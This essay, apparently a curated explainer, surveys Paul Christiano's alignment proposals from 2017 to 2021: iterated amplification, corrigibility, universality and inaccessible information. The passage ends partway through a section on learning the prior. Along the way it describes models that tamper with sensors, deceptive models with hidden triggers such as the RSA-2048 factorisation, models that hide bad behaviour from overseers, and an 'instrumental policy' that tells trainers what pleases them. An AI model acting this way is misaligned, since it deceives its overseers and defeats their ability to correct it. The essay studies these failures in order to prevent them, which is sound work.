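# Paul Christiano's alignment writing during his years at OpenAI, 2017–2021

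## The problem and the iterated amplification proposal, 2017–2018

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and worked at OpenAI until January 2021. During those years he published his ideas on his blog, ai-alignment.com, and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers.

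Most of those posts concern one problem. People train AI systems by judging what the systems do, and a capable enough system will do things that people cannot judge. Christiano proposed a way around this, called iterated amplification, and then looked for cases in which it fails. Much the same interest led him to leave OpenAI. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from spring 2021, he said he left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical issues.

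### When people can no longer judge the result

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour until it gets a high score. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the score, but people can rate examples of behaviour, and a second model can learn to predict the ratings. The overseer is the person, with or without help from AI, whose judgments supply this training signal.

In March 2018 Christiano described a fairly detailed design of this kind to have something definite to attack. One part of the system searches through possible sequences of actions. Another predicts what the system's sensors would record if it carried out each sequence. A third scores the sequences, and is trained on people's ratings of how good the predicted recordings seem. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks such a system might decisively outcompete humans, and that it would be unsafe.

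As the system improves, the reasons for its individual actions pass beyond what the raters can follow, and they can only ask whether the predicted recordings look good. But a camera can show a healthy city because the city is healthy or because someone has tampered with the camera, and tampering is often easier. The search is looking for whatever sequence the raters would score highest, so its full power goes into finding tampering that they would miss. Christiano considered telling the raters to check whether humans remain in control, and answered that they could at best tell whether humans *appear* to be in control. Nor did he think that they could judge directly whether a whole future world is good. (He saw a separate danger in the trained networks themselves, which might do well on every training case and then fail catastrophically on a rare new one.)

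This design lacks alignment in a deliberately narrow sense, now usually called intent alignment. In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant who buys apples because he wrongly thinks his employer prefers them to oranges is aligned but mistaken. Knowing more about her would make him a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise, since nobody had said what "trying" means for a trained network, and he found "what the operator wants" even harder to define. He gave the same definition on the podcast AXRP in 2021, with an AI that wants paperclips as the standard example of misalignment.

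Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's on the forum, objected to how narrow the definition was. Dai argued that an AI that sincerely wants to help could still corrupt human values, for instance by giving people power faster than their moral development can keep up, and that treating this as a matter of competence makes it look less pressing. Christiano kept the definition but retracted a line in his post calling the excluded problems much less urgent. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failures of alignment make the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called the figure made up, and because it uses his narrow definition, it leaves out most of what people normally worry about under the heading of AI risk.

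Two further requirements shaped the proposal. The first concerns what sort of AI to plan for. In November 2016, before he joined OpenAI, Christiano argued for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built by scaling up known machine-learning methods, with no new theory of intelligence. He put the chance of it at more than 10%, and thought this was enough to justify the work because researchers already knew roughly what such a system would look like and could start at once. He argued that the details they lacked would not change the problem much. Many researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that showing it to be impossible would mean ruling out every solution anyone might find, and that no existing argument came close. He added that if the problem was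 impossible, that would be well worth knowing early, since people would then have to coordinate on not building such systems.

The other requirement is competitiveness, meaning that an aligned system should cost little more and perform little worse than an unaligned one. Christiano worried that if everyone agreed to use only handicapped systems that people can control, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and if the technology were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake the rest. He therefore treated the unsafe design of March 2018 as a benchmark and asked how far any safe alternative fell short of it. According to the summary in AI Impacts, MIRI was more willing to settle for an aligned AI with very narrow capabilities.

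### How iterated amplification works

The standard presentation of the scheme is *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a curated set of a preface and 22 posts that began appearing on the Alignment Forum at the end of October 2018. Christiano had already written the posts on HCH (explained below), on capability and reliability amplification, and on prosaic AI in 2016, before he joined OpenAI. Two of the other posts are by guests, Ajeya Cotra and Andreas Stuhlmüller. The preface describes the research program as preliminary.

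Cotra's post starts from a trade-off between safety and ability. A model that imitates people is fairly safe because it stays within the range of known human behaviour, but this also keeps it from becoming better than people. A model that searches freely for whatever scores highest can far surpass people, but it can also go wrong in the ways described above. Iterated amplification is an attempt to surpass human ability using only the safer kind of training.

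The trick is to improve the thing that the model imitates. Take a question that the current model cannot answer: which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar? A person who may consult the model asks it how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. This is amplification: the person, together with copies of the model, gives better answers than the model alone. The next step, distillation, trains a new model to produce those answers directly and quickly, either by imitating the amplified overseer or by earning its approval. Then the person gets copies of the new model to work with, and the cycle begins again. In symbols, with H for the human and Aₙ for the model after n rounds:

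Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

In the first round the model is untrained, so the person ignores it and answers alone. OpenAI described the method as building up a training signal. In its account, people break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the previous model can already handle, and the results are used to train the next model to do those larger tasks unaided.

Christiano found a working example of this loop in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. The program learns to guess a good move and the winner from the position on the board. It uses both guesses to steer a 1,600-step search through possible continuations, and the search picks a better move than the guess alone. Training then moves the guess toward the search's choice, which makes the next search stronger. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) treats the search as amplification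 and the training of the guess as distillation.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero shows that such a loop can improve greatly after starting with no skill, but it is weaker evidence about alignment. The rules of Go determine who won even when both players are bad, so the program always has a check on its guesses from outside the loop. A person working with copies of a model on an open-ended question has no such check. Christiano said that the kind of search AlphaGo Zero uses would not preserve alignment if someone used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world, but he hoped that "think longer" would.

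If every step went perfectly, the loop would converge to what Christiano had described in January 2016 as HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree. Each Hugh has to do a little of the work and pass on easier questions than he received, because if every Hugh passes his question along unchanged, nobody ever answers it. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

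Distillation lets a model approximate the work of a large tree of people without anyone having to assemble them. Suppose each person asks four subquestions and the tree has five levels below the first person. It then contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 people, all working on one question. In the first round of training, a person answers alone and the model learns to imitate that person. In the second, a person consults four copies of that model, which amounts to the work of five people. The next three rounds reach 21, 85 and 341. In the sixth, each of the four copies stands in for a tree of 341 people, so the answer corresponds to the work of all 1,365. Each training step takes one person and at most four calls to the model.

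Debate is a closely related training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Beth Barnes, on another episode of AXRP (2021), presented it as an efficient way to give an overseer access to everything the model knows.

### What each round has to preserve

The safety argument is an induction that starts with a well-meaning person. If a well-meaning person with well-meaning helpers makes a well-meaning overseer, and if training under such an overseer gives a well-meaning model, then every later model is well-meaning too. The argument depends on what "well-meaning" means, because the property has to persist through many rounds of training.

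In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano settled on corrigibility, a word other writers had mostly used for narrow behaviours such as letting people press the off switch. He used it as broadly as possible, for a system that stays open to correction. Such a system helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they did not, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

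Christiano preferred corrigibility to exact agreement on values because he expected a corrigible agent to help correct errors in what it had learned. Suppose an agent has learned a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences and then builds a successor. If it simply pursues those preferences, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent can predict that the overseer would want the distortion removed, even if it cannot yet identify it, so its successor should be closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. He also thought corrigibility was fairly easy to learn, because predicting that people do not want a machine to lie to them is much simpler than devising a good lie, and a smarter model should predict it better.

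Christiano acknowledged that a model that has learned corrigible reasoning from examples may fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations, so learned corrigibility cannot protect against that sort of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had also warned that a system might seem corrigible while it is less able than humans, then turn to extreme behaviour once it reconsiders the same principle with more intelligence. Christiano disagreed because he thought corrigibility would shape how the system reasons and would not be a principle for it to reconsider. The induction depended on corrigibility, which nobody had yet defined, and he gave about even odds that a clean concept of it exists that people could articulate in advance.

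Christiano split the remaining work into three jobs. The first, capability amplification, means making the overseer smarter. Given a model that answers in a second, people have a day to build something better out of as many copies as they like. Christiano wanted to know which abilities a chain of such steps can reach, starting from a model that does nothing, and whether there are obstructions, or levels of ability that no step can cross. His hardest case, from October 2016, is a textbook on general relativity. The people in the tree have never encountered calculus, and each works for a single day, which may be too short for any of them to learn the theory. The understanding would have to be spread across thousands of people, none of whom has it individually, and what they write would still have to be correct. He said that this sounded like a hard problem and offered no solution.

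Reliability amplification deals with how errors accumulate. If each of the 1,365 people in the example gives a bad answer one time in a thousand, independently, and one bad answer spoils the result, the tree fails about three times in four. Christiano suggested having three copies of the system talk, each propose an action, and then vote. With a small failure rate ε, two of the three will be bad at once only about as often as ε². When any copy is bad, the other two are therefore usually good, and the scheme helps if the good copies can recognise a good proposal better than chance. But deliberation leaves less time for thinking about the task. If voting makes failures rarer by a factor R but reduces capability by Δ, and capability amplification adds Δ′ but makes failures more common by a factor R′, the combination makes progress only when Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R. Christiano thought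 this plausible but far from certain. Voting also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the good ones, since it can steer the outcome toward mistakes they will not notice.

The third job, security amplification, is to make the rare inputs that cause a system to behave badly several times harder to find with every round. For a person, such an input might be a phrase or an argument that is compelling for no good reason. A model that imitates people will inherit these weaknesses. Christiano's candidate method was meta-execution, in which each copy sees only a small piece of the input, or a description of a piece, so an attacker has to get a harmful message through all that processing intact. He later added a note to the post saying that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible.

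### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky made the most searching early criticism in a summary he wrote in March 2018. He published it as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky first objected that assembling aligned parts does not make the whole aligned. If a crowd of good people moved the parts of a computer by hand, their goodness would not influence what the program did, because none of them would know what it was doing. He called Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. He asked how it could be invented by people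 who each work for only one day and can learn algebra in that time. In his view, they would either blindly carry out the steps of some larger intelligence, which their good intentions could not steer, or fail to invent the technique. If the tree instead found a cleverer process that sought its members' approval, he expected that process to manipulate them. This objection extends the general relativity textbook example, which concerned ability, to include alignment.

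Christiano replied that he had never relied on good parts making a good whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures inside a system. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that a tree of aligned people can carry out unaligned optimization, and that if it does, "we're back to square one." He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that the scheme cannot work in principle, but it does not resolve Yudkowsky's example. Christiano never said how the tree would invent Hessian-free optimization, only that he expected to manage things that looked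 harder to him.

The other main objection concerns imitation. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about exact imitation because it would avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but very hard to check that it does nothing else, such as sending out phone signals through the computer's memory. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden ones. But imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. A human is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people exactly, including how they would behave inside a strange bureaucracy, would already be dangerously powerful, and somebody would have to align it first.

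Loosening the standard does not obviously help. A copy that is exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent may be safe, but one that is only good enough that a human judge cannot tell it from the person may contain anything the judge cannot detect. Yudkowsky also recalled Christiano's earlier suggestion to train a million different predictors and weed out the dishonest ones by testing them against real people, and pointed out that this would take a million times as much computation.

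Christiano conceded that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not counting on it. He had become quite pessimistic about the large collection of predictors, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail, a stricter standard than Yudkowsky's, which allowed about twentyfold. His copies would be imperfect and would "mess up all over the place", but he hoped to arrange things so that being less intelligent would not make them unaligned. For that he needed informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer with some view into the model's thinking could tell when an action served a hidden purpose. He also needed a way to find or rule out the situations in which a model would behave badly.

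Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, though he thought the scheme as it stood worked only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano thought both missing pieces were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He wrote that if someone convinced him one of them was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

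## Worst-case performance and universality, 2018–2019

Christiano had already written in February 2018 about one of the missing pieces, how to rule out situations in which a model behaves badly. Ordinary training shows how well a model does on average, on the kind of examples it was trained on. But he thought that powerful systems must never fail too badly, even in unfamiliar situations or with small probability, because they might do irreversible damage quickly. He considered this requirement one of the most likely reasons why aligning prosaic AI might be impossible. He noted that he did not work on any of the techniques he discussed.

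Christiano narrowed the problem by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly in a situation it cannot handle. It may act erratically or serve an attacker, much as insecure software does. This can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but it does not consistently push the world away from what people value, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to prevent every such case. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, a trading program fails benignly if it places senseless orders in a strange market, and malignly if it uses the confusion to move money into accounts it controls.

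The line between a mistake and a malign failure can blur. Suppose a system guesses what people want and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the guess. If the guess is even slightly wrong, the search works against people, and the mistake becomes a malign failure. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour would sharpen the distinction, but called this hope highly speculative.

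### Three ways to rule out malign failures

Christiano's plan relied on amplification to supply an overseer much smarter than the model in training. Such an overseer could plausibly recognise a malign action when shown one. The task was then to find a model that would never do anything its overseer would judge catastrophic. He suspected that other researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined people checking models much smarter than themselves.

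In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model trains on what the adversary finds. The search can always miss something. Christiano supposed that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so the 25th would take about a year and the 40th about 35,000 years. A search a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures in the same time. The world is far more complex than any training process, so it will produce failures that the search never reached. Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by giving it amplification or tools for reading the model's internal workings. The adversary could also succeed by getting the model to *think* in a way that might lead to catastrophe elsewhere, or it could tamper directly with part of the model's computation. Such tampering needs limits, since an adversary with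 too much control can make any model fail.

Verification aims to prove that no bad input exists. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard to find, though Christiano thought it might help to train a network to be easy to verify and to prove only some undemanding property of it. A worse obstacle is that nobody can write down exactly what to prove. One answer was to verify a fast model against a slow, trusted model of the overseer. If people trust a model of the first overseer, they can build a trusted model of the amplified one and extend the guarantee round by round. The first round still needs its own guarantee, and he hoped that a narrow range of questions would make one feasible.

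His other answer treats verification as adversarial training with a less restricted adversary. The simplest proof that a model is safe would check every possible input, which would make it impossibly long. Letting the adversary also use "attacks" that correspond to no real input makes its search easier, and a proof that even these attacks all fail can be much shorter.

The third technique, transparency, means looking inside the model. Christiano imagined that human evolution was a simulation run by aliens to train a mathematician. The aliens take some people out of the simulation and set them problems. The people always solve them, so their behaviour seems reliable. But by looking inside their heads, the aliens might learn that the people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

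Malign failures might be easier to detect by looking inside a network than benign ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and a part of the network can become intelligent only by being useful in training. So whatever would carry out a malign failure should already be active on the training examples, where an overseer can study it, even if the conditions that would trigger the failure have not occurred. Christiano warned that this reasoning was subtle and easy to get wrong. Even an overseer who knows where to look must still recognise what it finds. People would find it very hard to understand a model much smarter than they are, which is again why he wanted amplification to keep the overseer ahead of the model.

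He was also wary of fixing the failures that transparency uncovers. People could generate examples of a failure and train the model not to repeat it, but many rounds of this might remove only the failures they can understand. If they already doubted their methods and then found a potential catastrophe, he advised them to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that any of this would give a guarantee. He argued that even if an adversary found every failure, people would have no strong argument that it had. He also thought verification would require consulting a resource-intensive overseer far more often than training does, and that the ratio would worsen as the environment grew more complex. Christiano replied that the overhead could be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up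 most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that overhead was no clear obstruction. He also read the argument about active machinery as assuming that models do not generalise beyond their training. Christiano said he meant only that anything intelligent in the model must have done something in training, and Shah accepted this. Christiano did not answer Shah's doubt about adversarial training in the exchange.

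### An overseer that knows what the model knows

All three techniques assume that the overseer can recognise a bad action, but even an overseer smarter than the agent may fail to do so. In *Informed oversight*, jessicat (2016) described how a strong agent that controls a weaker agent's reward can still struggle to oversee it. Suppose an agent has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be the better writer and still reward the copy, because it cannot search every book and, unlike the agent, does not know which one was used.

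*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) tries to state what such an overseer would need. Its central idea, ascription universality, is roughly that a question-answering system is better informed than any simpler computation, whatever beliefs one ascribes to that computation. People can learn what the overseer believes by asking it. The agent may hide what it knows, so they have to infer its beliefs in other ways, such as assuming that a chess program is trying to win and working out from its moves what it must believe about the position. Christiano required the overseer to do better than the beliefs produced by *every* reasonable method, rather than trying to pick the correct one. A method is "reasonable" if it does not do the hard thinking itself.

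"Better informed" cannot mean more accurate on every question, since even a foolish system sometimes guesses right. Christiano defined it through the trust of a third party, say the people who run the system. Let 𝔼 stand for their expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is what people expect X to be once they have learned Φ. The right side is what they then expect the overseer's estimate of X to be.

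Suppose people learn that the overseer puts the chance that the story is copied at 90%, while the agent's internals suggest a belief of 10%. If the overseer dominates the agent, people must also say 90%. If they know only that the overseer's estimate is either 80% or 90%, with equal chances, they must say 85%. Nothing they learn about the agent's beliefs may move them away from the overseer's estimate.

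No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because there are always more complex ones. Christiano therefore defined a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources depend on the computation C they oversee. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, because a much more powerful overseer would need too many resources to be competitive.

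This would solve informed oversight by a short argument. Let U(a) measure how good action a really is, and let the overseer pay its own estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a)], as the reward. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher reward, and chooses a₁ over a₂. Then the overseer expects more from a₁. Take that as Φ, together with anything people learn about the agent's beliefs, and the definition gives

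𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ] > 0

People should therefore also expect a₁ to be better, whatever they learn about the agent's beliefs. In the story example, the agent knows that it copied, so the overseer knows too and can withhold the reward. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover an agent that stops choosing the rewarded action after training.

### Describing a situation without constructing it

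Christiano's example of such an agent behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. Nobody had factored this number by 2019, so no adversary could show the model its trigger in training, though someone might publish the factors years later. A universal overseer does not remove the danger, because it knows only what the model knows now, and a model need not "know" how it will act in circumstances that have never arisen.

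Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe the situation, and he called such a description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary could submit "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048", and the overseer would judge from the model's workings what the model would do. If the model would behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily, but it must still be feasible for a good model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second requirement excludes descriptions such as "a situation in which the model wants to kill everyone", which no model could pass. The standard of acceptable behaviour is low enough to allow honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest.

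Evan Hubinger worked this out in detail at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. In his version, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), an amplified copy of the model suggests a description α and estimates two probabilities. The penalty in training is their product:

penalty = P(α occurs in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

If the overseer thinks the factors have a 20% chance of appearing and that the model would then misbehave half the time, the penalty is 0.1. Impossible or far-fetched descriptions add little to the penalty, so nobody has to list forbidden ones.

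Hubinger also calculated how much assurance ordinary testing gives when failures are random. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably for n steps of training and will run for m steps in use, each step is independent, and nothing else is known about its failure rate. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is then m/(m + n + 1). After a million good steps, the risk is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps and about 50% over the next million. This estimate holds only if use looks exactly like training. A deceptive model would search for differences between the two, and the date might be enough to distinguish them. Its trigger could also be something that may not exist, such as a proof of the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis. An adversary required to show that the trigger could occur would also fail in that case.

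The penalty depends on the overseer's ability to see what the model would do, and Hubinger concluded that transparency determines whether the proposal works. The amplified model must know more about the model's workings than the model does. A suspicious overseer makes part of this easier, because it can treat any model it does not understand as unsafe. But training must then be able to find a capable model that can show that it is acceptable, which he considered the most critical condition. The design is also circular, since the overseer consists of copies of the model it oversees. He suggested using an older, trusted copy for oversight and retraining from an earlier point if it finds a problem.

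One reader worried that a model trained against such a penalty would learn to hide its bad behaviour from the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the penalty only has to work before a model starts trying to deceive anyone. He hoped to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, but he had not shown that such a property exists.

Shah was significantly more optimistic about the revised plan. He now saw that the transparency tools only have to make sense to the overseer, which can improve along with the model, so people need not follow every detail. He still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because a method could work in every observed case and still miss a trigger like the RSA factors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, has pursued a similar aim. It hopes to describe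 the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deceptive alignment, and train against those flags.

### Could any overseer be universal?

Christiano argued from cases and had not proved that HCH, debate or any other scheme is universal. The cases were mostly programs that search for a rule that fits past data and then apply it to new questions. If the rule reasons from explicit axioms, people in HCH can check that the axioms explain the data, come to believe them, and follow the deductions. If the rule simulates a room atom by atom, the simulation may contain facts about people in the room that are not stated in sentences. HCH would have to search for a translation between atoms and people, and judge it by how much it explains.

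His hardest case was a rule with no familiar interpretation, which fills in a large table of numbers by solving an optimisation problem and takes its forecast from one entry. The other entries may also describe the world, and HCH would have to learn what they mean from the success of that one forecast. Christiano thought a careful reasoner could probably do this, but called the discussion pretty speculative. He was less worried about AI systems that design other systems, because an overseer that understands the designer's reasons can use them to understand the design.

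HCH itself might also go wrong. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, ideas could spread because they are good at spreading, and some might amount to a malicious plan that no individual intends. Christiano proposed that HCH check its own transcripts by finding the best argument that a transcript is problematic, then asking whether that argument is right. Three checks vote, and a rejected transcript yields no answer. Suppose a computation turns malicious with probability ε, and a check, which is k times larger, does so with probability kε. A malicious computation then gets through with a probability of roughly k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, that is about one in ten billion. Voting works better here than in reliability amplification because the question has a yes-or-no answer. But the figure assumes that failures are independent. An input that corrupts most of the tree at once would also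 corrupt the checks, unless they can detect the attack with a computation too small to contain it. Shah wrote that he did not understand that part of the argument well.

Christiano did not expect HCH to be universal if its members could read any input, since some inputs would lead people astray. He wanted to restrict them to a small, safe range of inputs. But this conflicted with his definition, which requires the overseer to know every fact that the people judging it know. One reader pointed out that this requirement fails if someone thinks of a random number and keeps it secret. People with restricted inputs would likewise lose knowledge that they can use only when they see a lot at once. Christiano considered judging them from an equally restricted point of view, and the reader asked why anyone should trust that. He replied that it should still be reassuring if someone ignorant of chemistry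 would expect an AI to be safe. However, he blamed the awkwardness on a deficient definition, which he expected to replace.

Another reader objected to inferring beliefs from outputs. Mindermann and Armstrong had argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an agent of unknown rationality is not enough to determine what it wants, and the reader thought the same must hold for what it believes. This objection is weaker against Christiano's definition than against a method that has to find the agent's one true set of beliefs, because his overseer must beat all the reasonable candidates. His definition still depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", which he called the biggest source of informality in his account.

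*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) raises a worry about where a system's beliefs are located. A table listing all of a deceptive system's answers would give the same deceptive answers, but inspecting its workings would reveal no hidden beliefs because the table does no thinking. Distillation could produce something similar. Christiano agreed that the overseer has to dominate the training process that produced the table, which is much harder than dominating the table itself.

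Shah noticed a more basic gap in the definition. It requires people to trust the overseer, but they might do so because it persuaded them with wrong arguments. Christiano defended the subjective standard by arguing that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect harm, so a technique that removes those reasons has done what they asked. That standard is fair for a research proposal, but weaker than a guarantee that the model will not fail.

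Christiano had suggested that an overseer could come to trust an opaque process by checking its past answers. A reader asked how the overseer could rule out that the process tells the truth only when its answers can be checked, since this would fit the same record and might be almost as likely as general honesty. Christiano answered that such a process is probably not catastrophic unless it is also working to push the system off course. To know whether it is, the overseer would have to know what goes on inside the process.

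## Inaccessible information and learning the prior, 2020–2021

On 3 June 2020 Christiano directly addressed a problem raised in the discussion of universality, that an opaque process might give true answers only when people can check them. Suppose a model predicts very well what Alice will say next. People can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model probably represents her thoughts somewhere in order to predict so well, but people can't train it in the same way to answer "What is Alice thinking?" because they don't have the right answers to compare with. Christiano called facts of this kind inaccessible information.

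### What makes a fact accessible

A fact can become accessible in two ways. The first is for people to check it directly, with the help of other accessible facts. For example, an experiment can show what Alice does when someone offers her a job, but not what she would have done in conditions that nobody can create. The second is transfer, in which the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets further answers right. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow is an accurate physical simulation, the same simulation might also work for next year. Christiano considered this kind of transfer uncertain, and he did not know whether long-range forecasts are accessible. Information is accessible if people can reach it by repeating these two steps, and inaccessible otherwise.

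Christiano thought transfer was unlikely to reveal Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her words may already compute nearly everything needed to represent what she thinks, but it would need extra machinery to put that into English, and it can predict her words without that machinery. There is a similar gap between what a computer screen shows and whether someone has broken into the computer, and between a convincing argument and a correct one.

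One reader doubted that transfer helps even when it works, because people who have no reason to trust the transfer can't tell a model that transfers correctly from one that doesn't. The criticism is fair because a fact can be accessible under Christiano's definition even if nobody has good reason to rely on the answer.

### The instrumental policy

A partial remedy is to train the model to be accurate where people can check it, and at least consistent and plausible everywhere else. A model that only predicts Alice's words will fail this training, because it has no coherent account of her thoughts. A model that honestly translates what it has learned will pass, but so will one that gives whatever answer will most please the person training it. Christiano called this last approach the instrumental policy.

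Christiano had two reasons to fear that training would produce the instrumental policy. First, the reward is itself accessible, so a model that is good at predicting accessible facts can already predict it. The model then only has to learn to give the answers it predicts will be rewarded, whereas an honest model has to build new machinery for explaining what it knows. Second, the instrumental policy scores at least as well as honesty, because it tells the truth when people can check and says whatever they find most believable when they can't. It scores better if the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to them. A weak model would be bad at this because it would not understand its trainers, but Christiano expected that disadvantage to be gone by the time models reached human level.

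One reader thought an honest model should need less computation, since a dishonest model has to work out the truth and then also decide what to say. Another replied that an honest model also has to decide which truths to mention, how precisely, and with what caveats. The amount of computation may therefore not favour either policy. Christiano's argument shows that rewarding plausible answers cannot separate the two policies, but he left open which one training would produce.

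### Why it would be dangerous

Christiano's reason for expecting inaccessible information to be dangerous comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. If so, people with aligned AI could compete without having to stop everyone else's AI. But they have to recognise the strategy. If an AI can tell that plan A leads to many paperclips, and people cannot tell that the analogous plan A* leads to human flourishing, A* does not help them.

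The danger arises when people care about inaccessible facts, inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can use it to pursue ambitious long-term goals. To illustrate the second condition, Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. Its code would become unmaintainable, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and antagonize regulators, because these problems would not affect the measurements until it was too late. The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because *any* accessible goal that benefits from gaining influence is enough, whereas people do well only if how well things are really going is accessible.

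Wei Dai argued in 2019 that strategy-stealing conflicts with corrigibility. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also act on the user's mistakes about which resources are worth having, and an unaligned AI can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences the user would have on reflection. When Dai asked in 2020 whether those preferences might be inaccessible, Christiano agreed, because they depend on how good the situation actually is. This weakens his earlier case for corrigibility. He had argued that a model could easily learn that people want to stay informed and in control, but knowing what would keep them in control may require inaccessible information.

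He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own. Amplification helps when a model is faster or more experienced than the people training it, but he expected models eventually to learn things that no tree of people and assistants would produce. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and told Dai he had not become more pessimistic about it. He was trying to identify its hard cases, which he thought would be hard for other approaches too.

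Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) argued more broadly against searching for a system that scores well instead of designing one that people understand, the way they design aeroplanes and toothbrushes. To support this, Flint imagined a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the positions accurately far into the future. They would like it to explain what moves the planets, but because they don't know the law of gravity, they can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible.

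Christiano replied that in AI, search was badly outperforming design. He hoped that designers might one day close the gap, but saw his job as preparing for the worst about search. Another reader noted that a designed system would still have to learn things its designers never put in, so they would no longer understand all of the system after it had read a book. The planetary example also assumes that the network has found Newton's laws. Yet another reader pointed out that people in ancient times could predict the positions of stars without those laws. A network that had learned only such a method would contain no law of gravity to extract.

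Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was more pessimistic than Christiano about unlocking inaccessible information. An unaligned system can reason directly about how to make paperclips, while a system trained by amplification reasons about what a person would conclude after thinking for a long time, which is only a proxy for what people want. Kosoy expected reasoning indirectly to reduce performance. She thought there was probably an inherent trade-off, so that any method of reaching the hidden information would either open a new line of attack or slow the system down. She hoped instead for a period in which aligned superhuman systems exist and dangerous unaligned ones do not, so that people could use the aligned systems to build defences. This plan relies on a temporary lead and gives up on keeping aligned systems competitive indefinitely.

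### Giving the model a better prior

About a month later Christiano proposed a remedy. He now blamed the model's prior, the explanations it favours before training on any data. A neural network's prior is set only indirectly, by its architecture and training method, and may be nothing like what a sensible person would expect of the world.

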